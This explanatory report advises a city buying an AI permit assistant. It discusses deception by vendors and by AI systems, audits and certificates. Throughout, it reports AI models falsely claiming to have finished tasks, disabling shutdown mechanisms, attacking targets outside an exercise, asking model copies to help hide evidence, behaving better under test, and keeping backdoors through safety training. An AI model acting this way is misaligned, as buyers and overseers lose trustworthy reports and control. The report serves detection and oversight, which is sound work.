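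In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. The press accounts give no rates, so the size of the difference is unclear. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to play the problem down, which makes its admission more credible.

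Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. This may be a clue to the cause, since Jain said it is difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Pressure to finish may also make a false claim of completion more rewarding, though OpenAI has not established this. OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and reward correct behaviour in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. These rewards will help only if the graders can distinguish true reports from false ones.

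### What the sceptics say

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI deception with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The earlier researchers had relied on striking anecdotes without considering other explanations.

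The critics see the same habits in studies of AI deception, many of which use elaborate fictional scenarios. In one, a model blackmails an employee after finding evidence of an affair in an email. The model had few other ways to reach its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real company. In another study, the model's instructions were to achieve its goal "at all costs". The critics also object to describing the results in terms of what models want or understand. They argue that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor behaves at home.

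Researchers who build such scenarios accept much of this, including the need for control conditions when measuring how often a model misbehaves. But they point out that even a contrived scenario can disprove a developer's claim that its model always follows the rules, because one failure is enough. They also defend words like "goal", arguing that if a model plays a character, customers deal with that character, so its apparent goals matter.

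Experiments that vary the instructions have given each side some support. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had reported that some models disabled a mechanism meant to shut them down mid-task. In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that this stopped when the instructions stated clearly that the shutdown took priority. The models had apparently been following ambiguous instructions. Palisade later tested more versions and found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but didn't always remove it.

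The AI Security Institute saw a similar effect in Astra during simulated security exercises, which OpenAI describes. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Real instructions are often ambiguous, so behaviour that disappears when the wording is perfect still matters to buyers. Buyers can have the vendor state plainly what the assistant may do and that it must report any step it skipped.

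Critics are right that deception rates from staged scenarios don't carry over to ordinary use. A city needs to know how often its AI assistant's records are false, and it can measure that itself without knowing whether the assistant has goals.

### Comparing the assistant's reports with independent logs

The city can check the assistant's record against the access logs of its own flood map and land register. The assistant should have its own account on each system, include the application number in every request, and have no permission to change the logs. A short program can then compare each entry in the assistant's record with the logs.

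| The assistant's record | The city's log | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flood map checked, no risk found | No request for this application | The check never took place |
| Flood map checked, no risk found | Request failed | The check failed and the record hides it |
| Flood map checked, no risk found | Map returned "flood zone" | The assistant misread or misreported the result |
| No flood check listed | Request answered | The record is incomplete |

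Because the comparison is automatic, it can cover all 10,000 applications a year and catch false entries too rare to appear in a sample.

The logs can't show whether the assistant used what it retrieved. It may have opened a 40-page plan and overlooked the page with the stairs, or written "all pages reviewed" after reading three. Officials can catch this in the random files they read in full each week, if they choose the files after the assistant has submitted its record. They can also check more of the records that list unusually few problems, such as a difficult file with none, but should count those separately so that they don't distort the estimated error rate.

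To tell deception from a software fault, the city can switch off the assistant's access to the flood map for an hour, much as OpenAI did with its search tool. If the assistant records the failure, the city has some evidence of honest reporting. If the assistant records checks as completed, its false entries make the work look finished, as one would expect of deception. The assistant would find it hard to recognise the outage as a test, because real outages look the same. Officials would need to redo the affected checks before anyone gets a permit.

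Subtler faults may leave no trace in the logs. OpenAI found that monitors which see only a model's actions can catch highly destructive behaviour, but that deliberate underperformance looks much like honest mistakes. A vendor may offer a second AI model to review the assistant's work, which can help when there is a lot to check. A copy of the same model is a poor choice, because in some incidents Sol tried to get another copy to help conceal evidence.

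The city should also avoid recreating the incentive that produces false reports. It will reward records that look complete over accurate ones with gaps if it pays the vendor per completed file, or if officials rate records with gaps poorly and the vendor trains on those ratings. The form should therefore have a "could not check" box, and the city should not penalise the vendor for using it if the log confirms the failure.

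## Whether deception by vendors and by systems should be treated together

A vendor can mislead the city about the permit assistant, and the assistant can mislead the city about its own work. When the city lists risks, plans tests and writes a contract before buying, it has to decide each time whether to treat deception as one category or two. With one category, the same staff look for both kinds and the same contract terms cover both. With two, the purchasing department would probably handle false claims by the vendor, and the IT department would handle misreporting by the assistant.

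### The buyer's false belief

Suppose the city approves a house on land that floods because officials believed the assistant had checked the flood map. The vendor may have claimed the assistant always checks the map, knowing it doesn't. Or the vendor may have connected the map properly, but the assistant recorded a check it never ran. Either way, the officials hold the same false belief and the house floods. The functional definition of deception can cover both cases, since it doesn't require intent.

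Deception by vendors and by systems can also make evidence misleading in the same way. A buyer tests a product and infers how it behaves the rest of the time. That inference fails if a company prioritises investors' test orders, as Nate allegedly did, or if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The best-documented example comes from the car industry.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

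In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began to design a diesel engine for the US market. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy, so they used software to cheat the emissions tests. US regulators tested cars indoors on rollers, following published driving patterns. The software recognised these patterns and kept the emission controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

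Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. For about 18 months afterwards, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data that pointed to "innocent mechanical and technological problems". In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company, which pleaded guilty in 2017.

A week after the accusation, the EPA (2015) wrote to car makers that it might add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use. Such tests don't depend on who or what caused the gap. If the software had learned by itself to recognise the rollers, the same road measurements would have exposed it.

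### Defeat devices in AI

US emissions law calls software like Volkswagen's a *defeat device*. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, extends the term to AI and makes the strongest published case for a single category. In his definition, a system contains a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

- Some property of the input differs between tests and ordinary use.
- The system behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the system nor its operator discloses this.
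- The system scores better on the test's stated criterion under test than in use.

A model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test fails the second condition, so it has no defeat device. Whether somebody built the device in or it emerged in training is a separate matter for Ferrara.

In one of his examples, a vendor swapped models. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public ranking of language models, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its rules as it expected, and then changed the rules.

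Ferrara sorted thirty cases by origin, classing nineteen as emergent and eleven as engineered. These counts don't show which origin is more common, because he chose at most two cases for each combination of trigger and behaviour. He also acknowledges a dispute over the main experiments behind the emergent cases. The results of those experiments vary with the wording of the researchers' instructions.

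Ferrara's category is too wide because it includes models that judge writers of African American English more harshly but describe African Americans positively when asked about them directly. This is a serious bias, but the dialect is hardly a sign that the model is being tested. The category is also too narrow for a buyer like the city, which has to worry about deception that doesn't defeat a test as well. An assistant that invents flood checks equally often in tests and in use has no defeat device, and neither does a vendor that makes up an accuracy figure without running a test.

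### Vendors deceived by their own systems

Treating the two kinds of deception separately can also hide cases in which false information passes from the system to the vendor and on to the buyer. Suppose a vendor advertises that its assistant completes 99.8% of the required checks, and calculates this figure from the assistant's own records. If the assistant skips the flood map check for 3% of applications but records it as done, the figure stays at 99.8%. The engineer who produced the figure and the salesperson who quotes it both believe it.

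This can happen in other parts of the vendor's work too. A programming agent may report that it ran tests it never ran. A second AI model may grade the assistant's answers, and Ferrara warns that such a model may behave differently when someone is checking it, and its bias can then enter the system it helps to train.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give an example of deception that harms the provider as well as the user. An AI system tells a user that it isn't collecting data, in line with the provider's policy, but stores the conversation anyway. The user loses privacy, and the provider faces greater legal liability for a statement it never approved.

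An honest vendor can make false claims without knowing it. If a city assigns "vendor claims" to one team and "system behaviour" to another, it may question the vendor's staff, find them truthful, and wrongly conclude that the vendor's claims are accurate.

### Blaming the software

Another argument for treating the two together is that separate categories would give vendors an excuse. Volkswagen's employees blamed technical faults when regulators asked about the emissions. An AI vendor could make a similar claim more plausibly, since it may be true that nobody programmed the behaviour.

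Experiments suggest that the excuse might work on ordinary people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In one version of a second experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and the average ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be an important cause too, but this reduced only the causal role they gave the user, not the AI's.

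Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied how people reassign blame when they can't assign it to the AI. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in invented cases and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check, 69 (36%) gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given the same answer the first time gave very different answers the second time.

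| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The last one's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who settled on 55% gave the system's whole share to the company. The one who settled on 47% scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The last one lowered the company's share and blamed the victim and the user more. In 73% of all the answers that had blamed the system, some of its share went to the victim or the user. In 27%, they received more than proportional scaling would have given them.

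Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because in two of the four stories the company played no part in causing the harm. The participants also decided alone and online, rather than deliberating as a jury. Still, the result should worry a city, because it would probably be the user if a resident sued over a flooded house.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because the rule covers use, it would bind a Californian city as well as its vendor. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault, so a vendor might still claim that no reasonable company would have expected the false flood checks. But the rule removes the crudest version of the excuse without putting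 companies and software into one category. The danger that vendors will blame their systems is therefore a reason for a clear rule about who is responsible for a system, but only a weak reason for merging the categories.

### Why companies and models need different remedies

Courts can punish companies and people. Volkswagen accepted legal responsibility for its employees' acts and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. The penalties and charges applied to the company and its staff, not to the software. According to a complaint by the Maryland Attorney General, the head of Volkswagen's US business told an audience that "our company was dishonest".

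Punishing Volkswagen and repairing its cars required separate measures. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists the modifications that regulators approved for different models between January 2017 and July 2018, as well as one that they rejected.

Penalties also affect companies and models differently. Suppose a false accuracy figure earns a vendor $200,000 if nobody notices and costs it $600,000 if somebody does. If *q* is the chance that somebody notices, the vendor's average gain from lying is

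200,000(1 − *q*) − 600,000*q* = 200,000 − 800,000*q*.

Lying is profitable for the vendor only while *q* is below 25%. A larger penalty lowers this limit, and the vendor can change its behaviour as soon as it hears about the penalty. Training gives a model a similar incentive when a grader catches some false records and rewards others. After training, however, a fine on the vendor does not change the model until the vendor retrains, restricts or withdraws it. Retraining may not remove the deception. Ferrara cites research in which deceptive behaviour that researchers had built into models survived safety training, and some of that training made the behaviour harder to detect.

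Deception by vendors and deception by systems also leave different evidence. Volkswagen's engineers disagreed about the software at a meeting, supervisors knew of it, and the company admitted to obstruction of justice after employees destroyed documents. An investigator can find traces of all this, and any of the people involved could have become a whistleblower. A model that learned to misreport in training leaves no such traces, so its developer has to look for the behaviour with experiments, logs or techniques that examine the model's internal computations. Gipiškis and colleagues class the last of these as experimental. The division isn't strict, since an employee can reveal what a developer's experiments found.

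The two kinds of deception also cast doubt on different things. If the vendor lied about the assistant's accuracy, the city should doubt the vendor's other claims, including the name of the model and the certificates. If the assistant invents flood checks, the city should doubt its other entries, and every other city that uses it should check the entries it made for them, but the vendor's certificates are hardly less credible.

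Calling a system "deceptive" can also lead the people who repair it to the wrong fix. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception*, describe some language models as mimics, which repeat common mistakes from their training data. They concede that some readers may not call this deception, because the system may not "know" that it is spreading false beliefs. They suggest that an AI "lie detector", which compares a model's output with its internal representation of the truth, could help against strategic deception and flattery. The detector would do little about an assistant that had learned an outdated flood boundary, because the output would match what the model had learned.

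### How published lists divide the matter

Research surveys usually leave vendors out. *AI Deception*, by Chen and colleagues, classifies deception by the form it takes in a system. It can appear in the system's output (such as bluffing), in its reasoning (such as unfaithful explanations), or in how it handles its surroundings (such as gaming an evaluation or colluding with other systems). One episode can belong to all three classes, but the classification does not cover lies told by a vendor's salespeople.

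Gipiškis and colleagues join the two to some extent. Their catalogue, which they wrote for people who draft safety standards, gives three causes of deceptive behaviour:

- The developer trained, programmed or configured the system to deceive.
- Deception is the best way for a system that can plan to reach the goal it has.
- The training data repeated false information, or the people who rated the system's answers were biased.

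A related entry covers models that underperform in safety tests. It lists developers, malicious outsiders and accidents in training as possible causes, and mentions Volkswagen as a precedent. Like Ferrara, the catalogue groups cases by effect and then separates them by cause. The catalogue includes a developer's deception only when it works through the system, so it doesn't cover an invented figure in a brochure. Gipiškis and colleagues describe their categories as a search aid, not a taxonomy, but a city that used the catalogue as a checklist would have to add such claims.

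SB 53, a California law of 2025, covers deception by developers of the most capable AI models and deception by the models themselves, but under different rules. Both rules bind the developer, since the state can't impose duties on a model. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe (Mayer Brown, 2025). Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A separate provision prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For the largest developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety framework (ZwillGen).

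### Four combinations

A vendor and its system can each be honest or not, which gives four combinations. Here, an honest vendor states only what it believes after reasonable checks, and an honest system produces an accurate record of its work.

| | The assistant's record is accurate | The assistant's record is false |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor is honest | The vendor measured 95% in other cities and explains how. The assistant notes when the flood map is offline. Checks that work: a trial on the city's own files, then a weekly sample. | The vendor believes that every check takes place, because the assistant's records list them all. Checks that work: comparing the records with the city's logs, and switching off the flood map for an hour. |
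| The vendor is dishonest | The vendor measured 88% and claims 95%, or its staff secretly correct the trial files. Checks that work: asking for the original test report, and mixing trial files in with ordinary work. | The vendor tunes the assistant to tick every box, because complete records sell better. Checks that work: the city's own logs and hidden trial files, the right to inspect the vendor's documents, and whistleblowers. |

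Even if the vendor is honest and the record is accurate, the city needs a trial, because a figure measured elsewhere may not hold for its own files, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

When the vendor is honest but the record is false, talking to the vendor makes matters worse at first, because its staff will confidently repeat what the assistant reported. They become useful once the city shows them its logs. A vendor that sees the logs and still advertises "every check completed" is no longer honest, so the product can move down a row even if the software hasn't changed.

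An accurate record can help expose a dishonest vendor. If the assistant takes ten seconds per application in ordinary work but took forty minutes per application in the trial, people probably handled the trial files. The city should receive the records as the assistant writes them, before the vendor can edit them.

The last combination shows what can go wrong when a list of risks has separate entries for deception by the vendor and by the assistant. The city might rely on the vendor's monitoring to catch false records, and on the assistant's records to catch false claims by the vendor. Each safeguard depends on the honesty of the party that provides it, so if both are dishonest, both safeguards fail at once and appear to confirm each other. The city's list should therefore have a single entry for false beliefs about the assistant, with the possible causes beneath it and at least one safeguard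 that neither the vendor nor the assistant can influence.

### Which decisions need one category and which need two

The case for treating the two kinds of deception together is strongest in the design of tests. The city can draw two random sets of 150 defective applications and submit one through the vendor's trial account and the other through the account officials use every day. Suppose the assistant clears 3 of the defective applications in the trial account and 18 in the ordinary one. If the account made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in a thousand such comparisons. The test can detect the difference whether the vendor sends the trial account to a better model, the vendor's staff correct the trial files, or the model recognises the trial and behaves differently.

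Finding the cause takes further tests. If attestation shows the same model behind both accounts, the vendor hasn't swapped it, though people or different standing instructions could still explain the gap. Ferrara proposes changing one type of clue at a time, such as the file format, account details, apparent identity of the user or signs of monitoring, to see which changes the behaviour. Nobody has yet validated this procedure. It also can't fully show whether the vendor or the model is responsible, because either the vendor's routing software or a model that can read the account's name could be reacting to that name.

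A contract needs both approaches, but it should make a single promise about results. The vendor could promise that every check in the assistant's record took place and pay a fixed sum for each false entry, whatever caused it. The city then doesn't have to prove what a salesperson knew or whether a model can deceive. Vendors can't guarantee how a language model behaves, but they can test it, limit it or choose another one more easily than the city can, and they can include the remaining risk in the price.

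The remedies should differ. The city should be able to cancel the contract and recover its losses without a cap if the vendor knew about a false statement. If the system misreported something without the vendor's knowledge, the contract can set a deadline for repair and let the city cancel if the repair fails. If an honest vendor faced the penalty for fraud whenever its assistant invented an entry, it would have a good reason to hide the next one.

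SB 53 is a model for a duty to report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those reports go to the state, not to customers, and the law doesn't cover an ordinary permit vendor, so the city would have to write a similar duty into its contract.

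When the city finds a false entry, officials should first stop relying on the assistant's records, recheck the affected applications and copy the logs, whatever the cause. They should copy the logs before telling the vendor, in case the vendor is responsible. If there is evidence that the vendor lied, the city should give it to its lawyers, and perhaps to a regulator, and re-examine the vendor's other claims. If the assistant misreported without the vendor's knowledge, the vendor and the developer need the examples, other buyers need a warning, and the assistant needs to be repaired.

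The city should test any repair without relying on the vendor's account of what it does. In 2014 Volkswagen updated the software in cars already on the road so that it could better recognise emissions tests by tracking the angle of the steering wheel. It told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

Deception by vendors and deception by systems have to be treated separately when assigning blame. An incident report can name the assistant as a cause, but a person or organisation has to answer for the harm. That may be a vendor that configured the assistant to mislead or that ignored a warning, a developer that concealed a known fault, or the city, if its own logs showed the problem and nobody read them.

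Blame is harder to assign when everyone took reasonable care and the false records came from training. Ferrara leaves open who should be culpable for a device that nobody installed. The city may not need to find a culprit, because a vendor that promised results must pay when they fall short, even if it did nothing wrong. From 9 December 2026, as Nguyen and colleagues note, the EU will apply a similar principle to newly released AI products, making companies liable without proof of negligence. Those rules compensate individuals, so a European resident with a flooded basement might be able to use them, but the city would still depend on its contract.

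## Certificates and independent audits

The checks so far use the city's own files, logs and staff. A city short of all three may prefer to rely on an outside expert who has already examined the vendor, and the permit vendor claims to hold certificates from such experts. An *audit* is an examination by an independent party with access to non-public information, and it ends with a stated conclusion. Vendors' certificates are usually based on audits, but the auditors mostly examine how a company manages its security or its AI, and seldom how well a particular system works.

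### What a SOC 2 report covers

US software vendors most often produce a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules. An accounting firm examines a company's *controls*, the procedures it uses to protect its systems and customers' data. Every report covers security. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether its systems process data completely and accurately. For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

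One of the permit vendor's controls might require two engineers to approve every change to the assistant. The auditor could check 25 changes from the past year for both approvals and, if all 25 have them, report no exceptions. The engineers may still have approved an update that doubled the number of defective applications the assistant clears, and the auditor would not have noticed because they checked only the approvals. Including processing integrity in the audit would bring the report closer to the vendor's 95% claim, but the auditor would still be testing the vendor's procedures against the vendor's own specifications.

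A SOC 2 report is not a certification, according to podcast notes in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine. It contains an accountant's opinion, which can include reservations. A vendor can truthfully advertise that it "has a SOC 2 report" even if the auditor found that former employees could still log in. The city therefore has to read the opinion and the list of exceptions, which vendors usually share only under a confidentiality agreement.

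### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide what to do about them, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. A certification body checks this and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with shorter audits during that time.

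Under the standard, the organisation sets its own limits on acceptable risk. If the vendor had decided that clearing 40% of defective applications was acceptable, recorded the decision and reviewed it every year, an auditor might question its judgement, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The vendor also proposes the scope of the certificate. A company could have its office chatbot certified and mention the certificate in a brochure for its permit assistant, so the city should check which products the scope includes.

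Both documents have some value. A vendor that controls access to its servers is less likely to leak residents' floor plans, and one that records every model change can tell the city about updates. Neither document is evidence that the assistant classifies applications correctly or that its records are true.

### A certificate for the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a certificate in 2025 that comes closer to what the city wants. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, in areas such as reliability and accountability. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, says ISO/IEC 42001 concerns governance across an organisation, while AIUC-1 concerns individual agents. The auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC sends the agent thousands of hostile prompts before issuing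 a certificate. AIUC then repeats its technical tests every quarter.

In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that one of its products had gone through more than 900 such tests, including tests for invented facts and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, as an applicant might in a building plan. But the city can't work out from the number of tests how often the assistant will fail. If an agent passed all 900, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.3%, but only if the tests were a random sample of the cases it meets in use. Testers write the tests to be difficult, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

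*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on 19 October that the AICPA, an accounting body, and AIUC would offer a joint certification for AI systems and agents. It combines the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

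### Who pays the auditor and who checks it

A buyer who relies on a certificate relies on several organisations at once.

| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a company's systems and data | A company's management of its AI | One AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who gathers the evidence | An accounting firm | A certification body | An audit firm, with AIUC running the technical tests |
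| Who issues the result | The accounting firm | The certification body | AIUC |
| Who oversees the auditor | State boards of accountancy, and other accountants through peer review | An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the US | AIUC |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |

An accreditation body examines the certifiers. Schellman (2026) says it was the first firm that ANAB accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Other firms can legally sell certificates without any accreditation, so the city should look up the certifier as well as the certificate. For SOC 2, accountants from other firms review an audit firm's work about every three years. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols in the peer review programme, so enrolment alone does not show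 that its work has been reviewed.

Having the vendor pay saves money, because one audit can serve three hundred customers. It also gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit than those the factories hired themselves, and the factories assigned to them then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

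AIUC has an additional conflict of interest. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that the company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The article compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and gave many inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to certify strictly, because they would bear the losses if certified agents caused damage.

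The reply has some merit, but AIUC collects its fees before any claims arrive, and it can limit what its policies cover. If the permit assistant wrongly delays a resident's application, AIUC may lose nothing. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which part of its product to submit.

### The Delve case

Delve, a San Francisco start-up, sold software that was supposed to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days instead of months. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and it raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026 an anonymous author writing as deepdelver accused the company in *Delve* of selling fake compliance. The author worked for one of Delve's customers and had compared notes with people at others.

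The dispute had begun in December 2025, when an email told several hundred customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to anyone on the internet. The email also called the reports fraudulent. The article made three main accusations:

- Delve's software supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and customers only had to click "accept".
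- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and audit firms signed them with little or no checking.
- Delve published "trust pages" that listed a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work.

According to the article, Delve cut its price for the author's company from $15,000 to $6,000 during one sales call, with an ISO 27001 security certificate and a 200-hour security test included. The author says the company never got the test.

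The article's strongest evidence comes from text searches of 494 leaked SOC 2 files. One sentence about security software appears in 493 of them, and a phrase with the same grammatical mistake appears in 492. Some files contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its own business. In all 259 Type II files, the auditor concluded that the same four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. One concerned changes in the roles of key staff.

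Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, told customers by email in December that the claims were false and that their audit reports were valid. He confirmed that a document with links to draft reports had been public by mistake. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that, after the article appeared, Delve disputed it and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to rival companies. According to Infinity Compliance, which appears to repeat reporting by the *Economic Times*, Delve said in a statement on 4 April that investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. Kocalar confirmed that Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, its early investor.

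Templates could explain much of the similar wording, since companies that use the same cloud services need similar controls and the same descriptions can be reused. Templates explain the test results less well. If 95% of companies made no significant change among their key staff in a given period, the chance that 259 separate companies all made none would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. Even if the share were 99%, the chance would be only 7%. The 259 conclusions are therefore very unlikely to come from 259 real tests.

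The calculation doesn't show what the auditors did next. Delve called the files drafts, and an auditor could have replaced the standard text after examining the evidence. Checking this would require the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Links to customers' draft reports were public | Delve confirmed it |
| One sentence appears in 493 of 494 SOC 2 files | The author's count; the author published the files, so others can repeat it |
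| Customers submitted invented evidence | Alleged; the author admits that the author's own company did so |
| Delve wrote the conclusions and auditors signed them unchecked | Alleged; Delve denies it |
| Delve or its auditors broke the law or professional rules | No court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding by early November 2026 |

The author admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, and that software then used those policies to answer its customers' security questions. This admission makes the account more believable because it reflects badly on the company. But the author is anonymous, so nobody can question them or check what they stood to gain.

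The AICPA has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had already warned about unrealistic deadlines and about sellers of audit software who promise good results. In April, AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) covered how business arrangements with these sellers threaten an auditor's independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new instructions from May. When a firm's schedule looks implausibly fast, reviewers should compare several of its SOC 2 engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. These measures apply to accounting firms, not to software companies such as Delve.

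Buyers can use the same method. A city with SOC 2 reports from several vendors can look for sentences that appear in more than one, especially in the test results. *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, suggests asking which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the findings are plausible. The answers also matter legally, because IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be the ones held liable.

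### Four assurance levels

Even a careful auditor may see only what the company chooses to show. WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 US prosecutors charged a former senior manager at a federal contractor with hiding security deficiencies from an audit. The charge is an allegation, but it shows why a buyer needs to know what an auditor took on trust. Auditors who examine the permit office's vendor also learn little about the developer that trained the model.

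*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the developers of the most capable models. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, at one of four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The table lists what the auditor would see at each level and what they would still have to assume.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
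|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its chain of thought, and some internal information | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving | $1 million or more |
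| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including the weights, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware, surprise visits and several separate teams | Little, apart from unknown ways to evade the checks and unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

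At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they can't detect intentional concealment. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, which can expose sloppy work or selective reporting of favourable results. At AAL-3, they should detect most concealment. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out significant deception by the company, using a method closer to arms control verification than to financial auditing.

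In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment. The two highest levels were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with significant investment. They therefore recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would gain business from it. However, the proposal also describes in detail what each kind of audit would miss, which suggests it is more than marketing.

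### What each level could show about a model that recognises tests

The levels measure how little the auditor has to trust the company. A model that behaves better during testing can mislead its own developer, so an honest company could pass an audit and still supply such a model.

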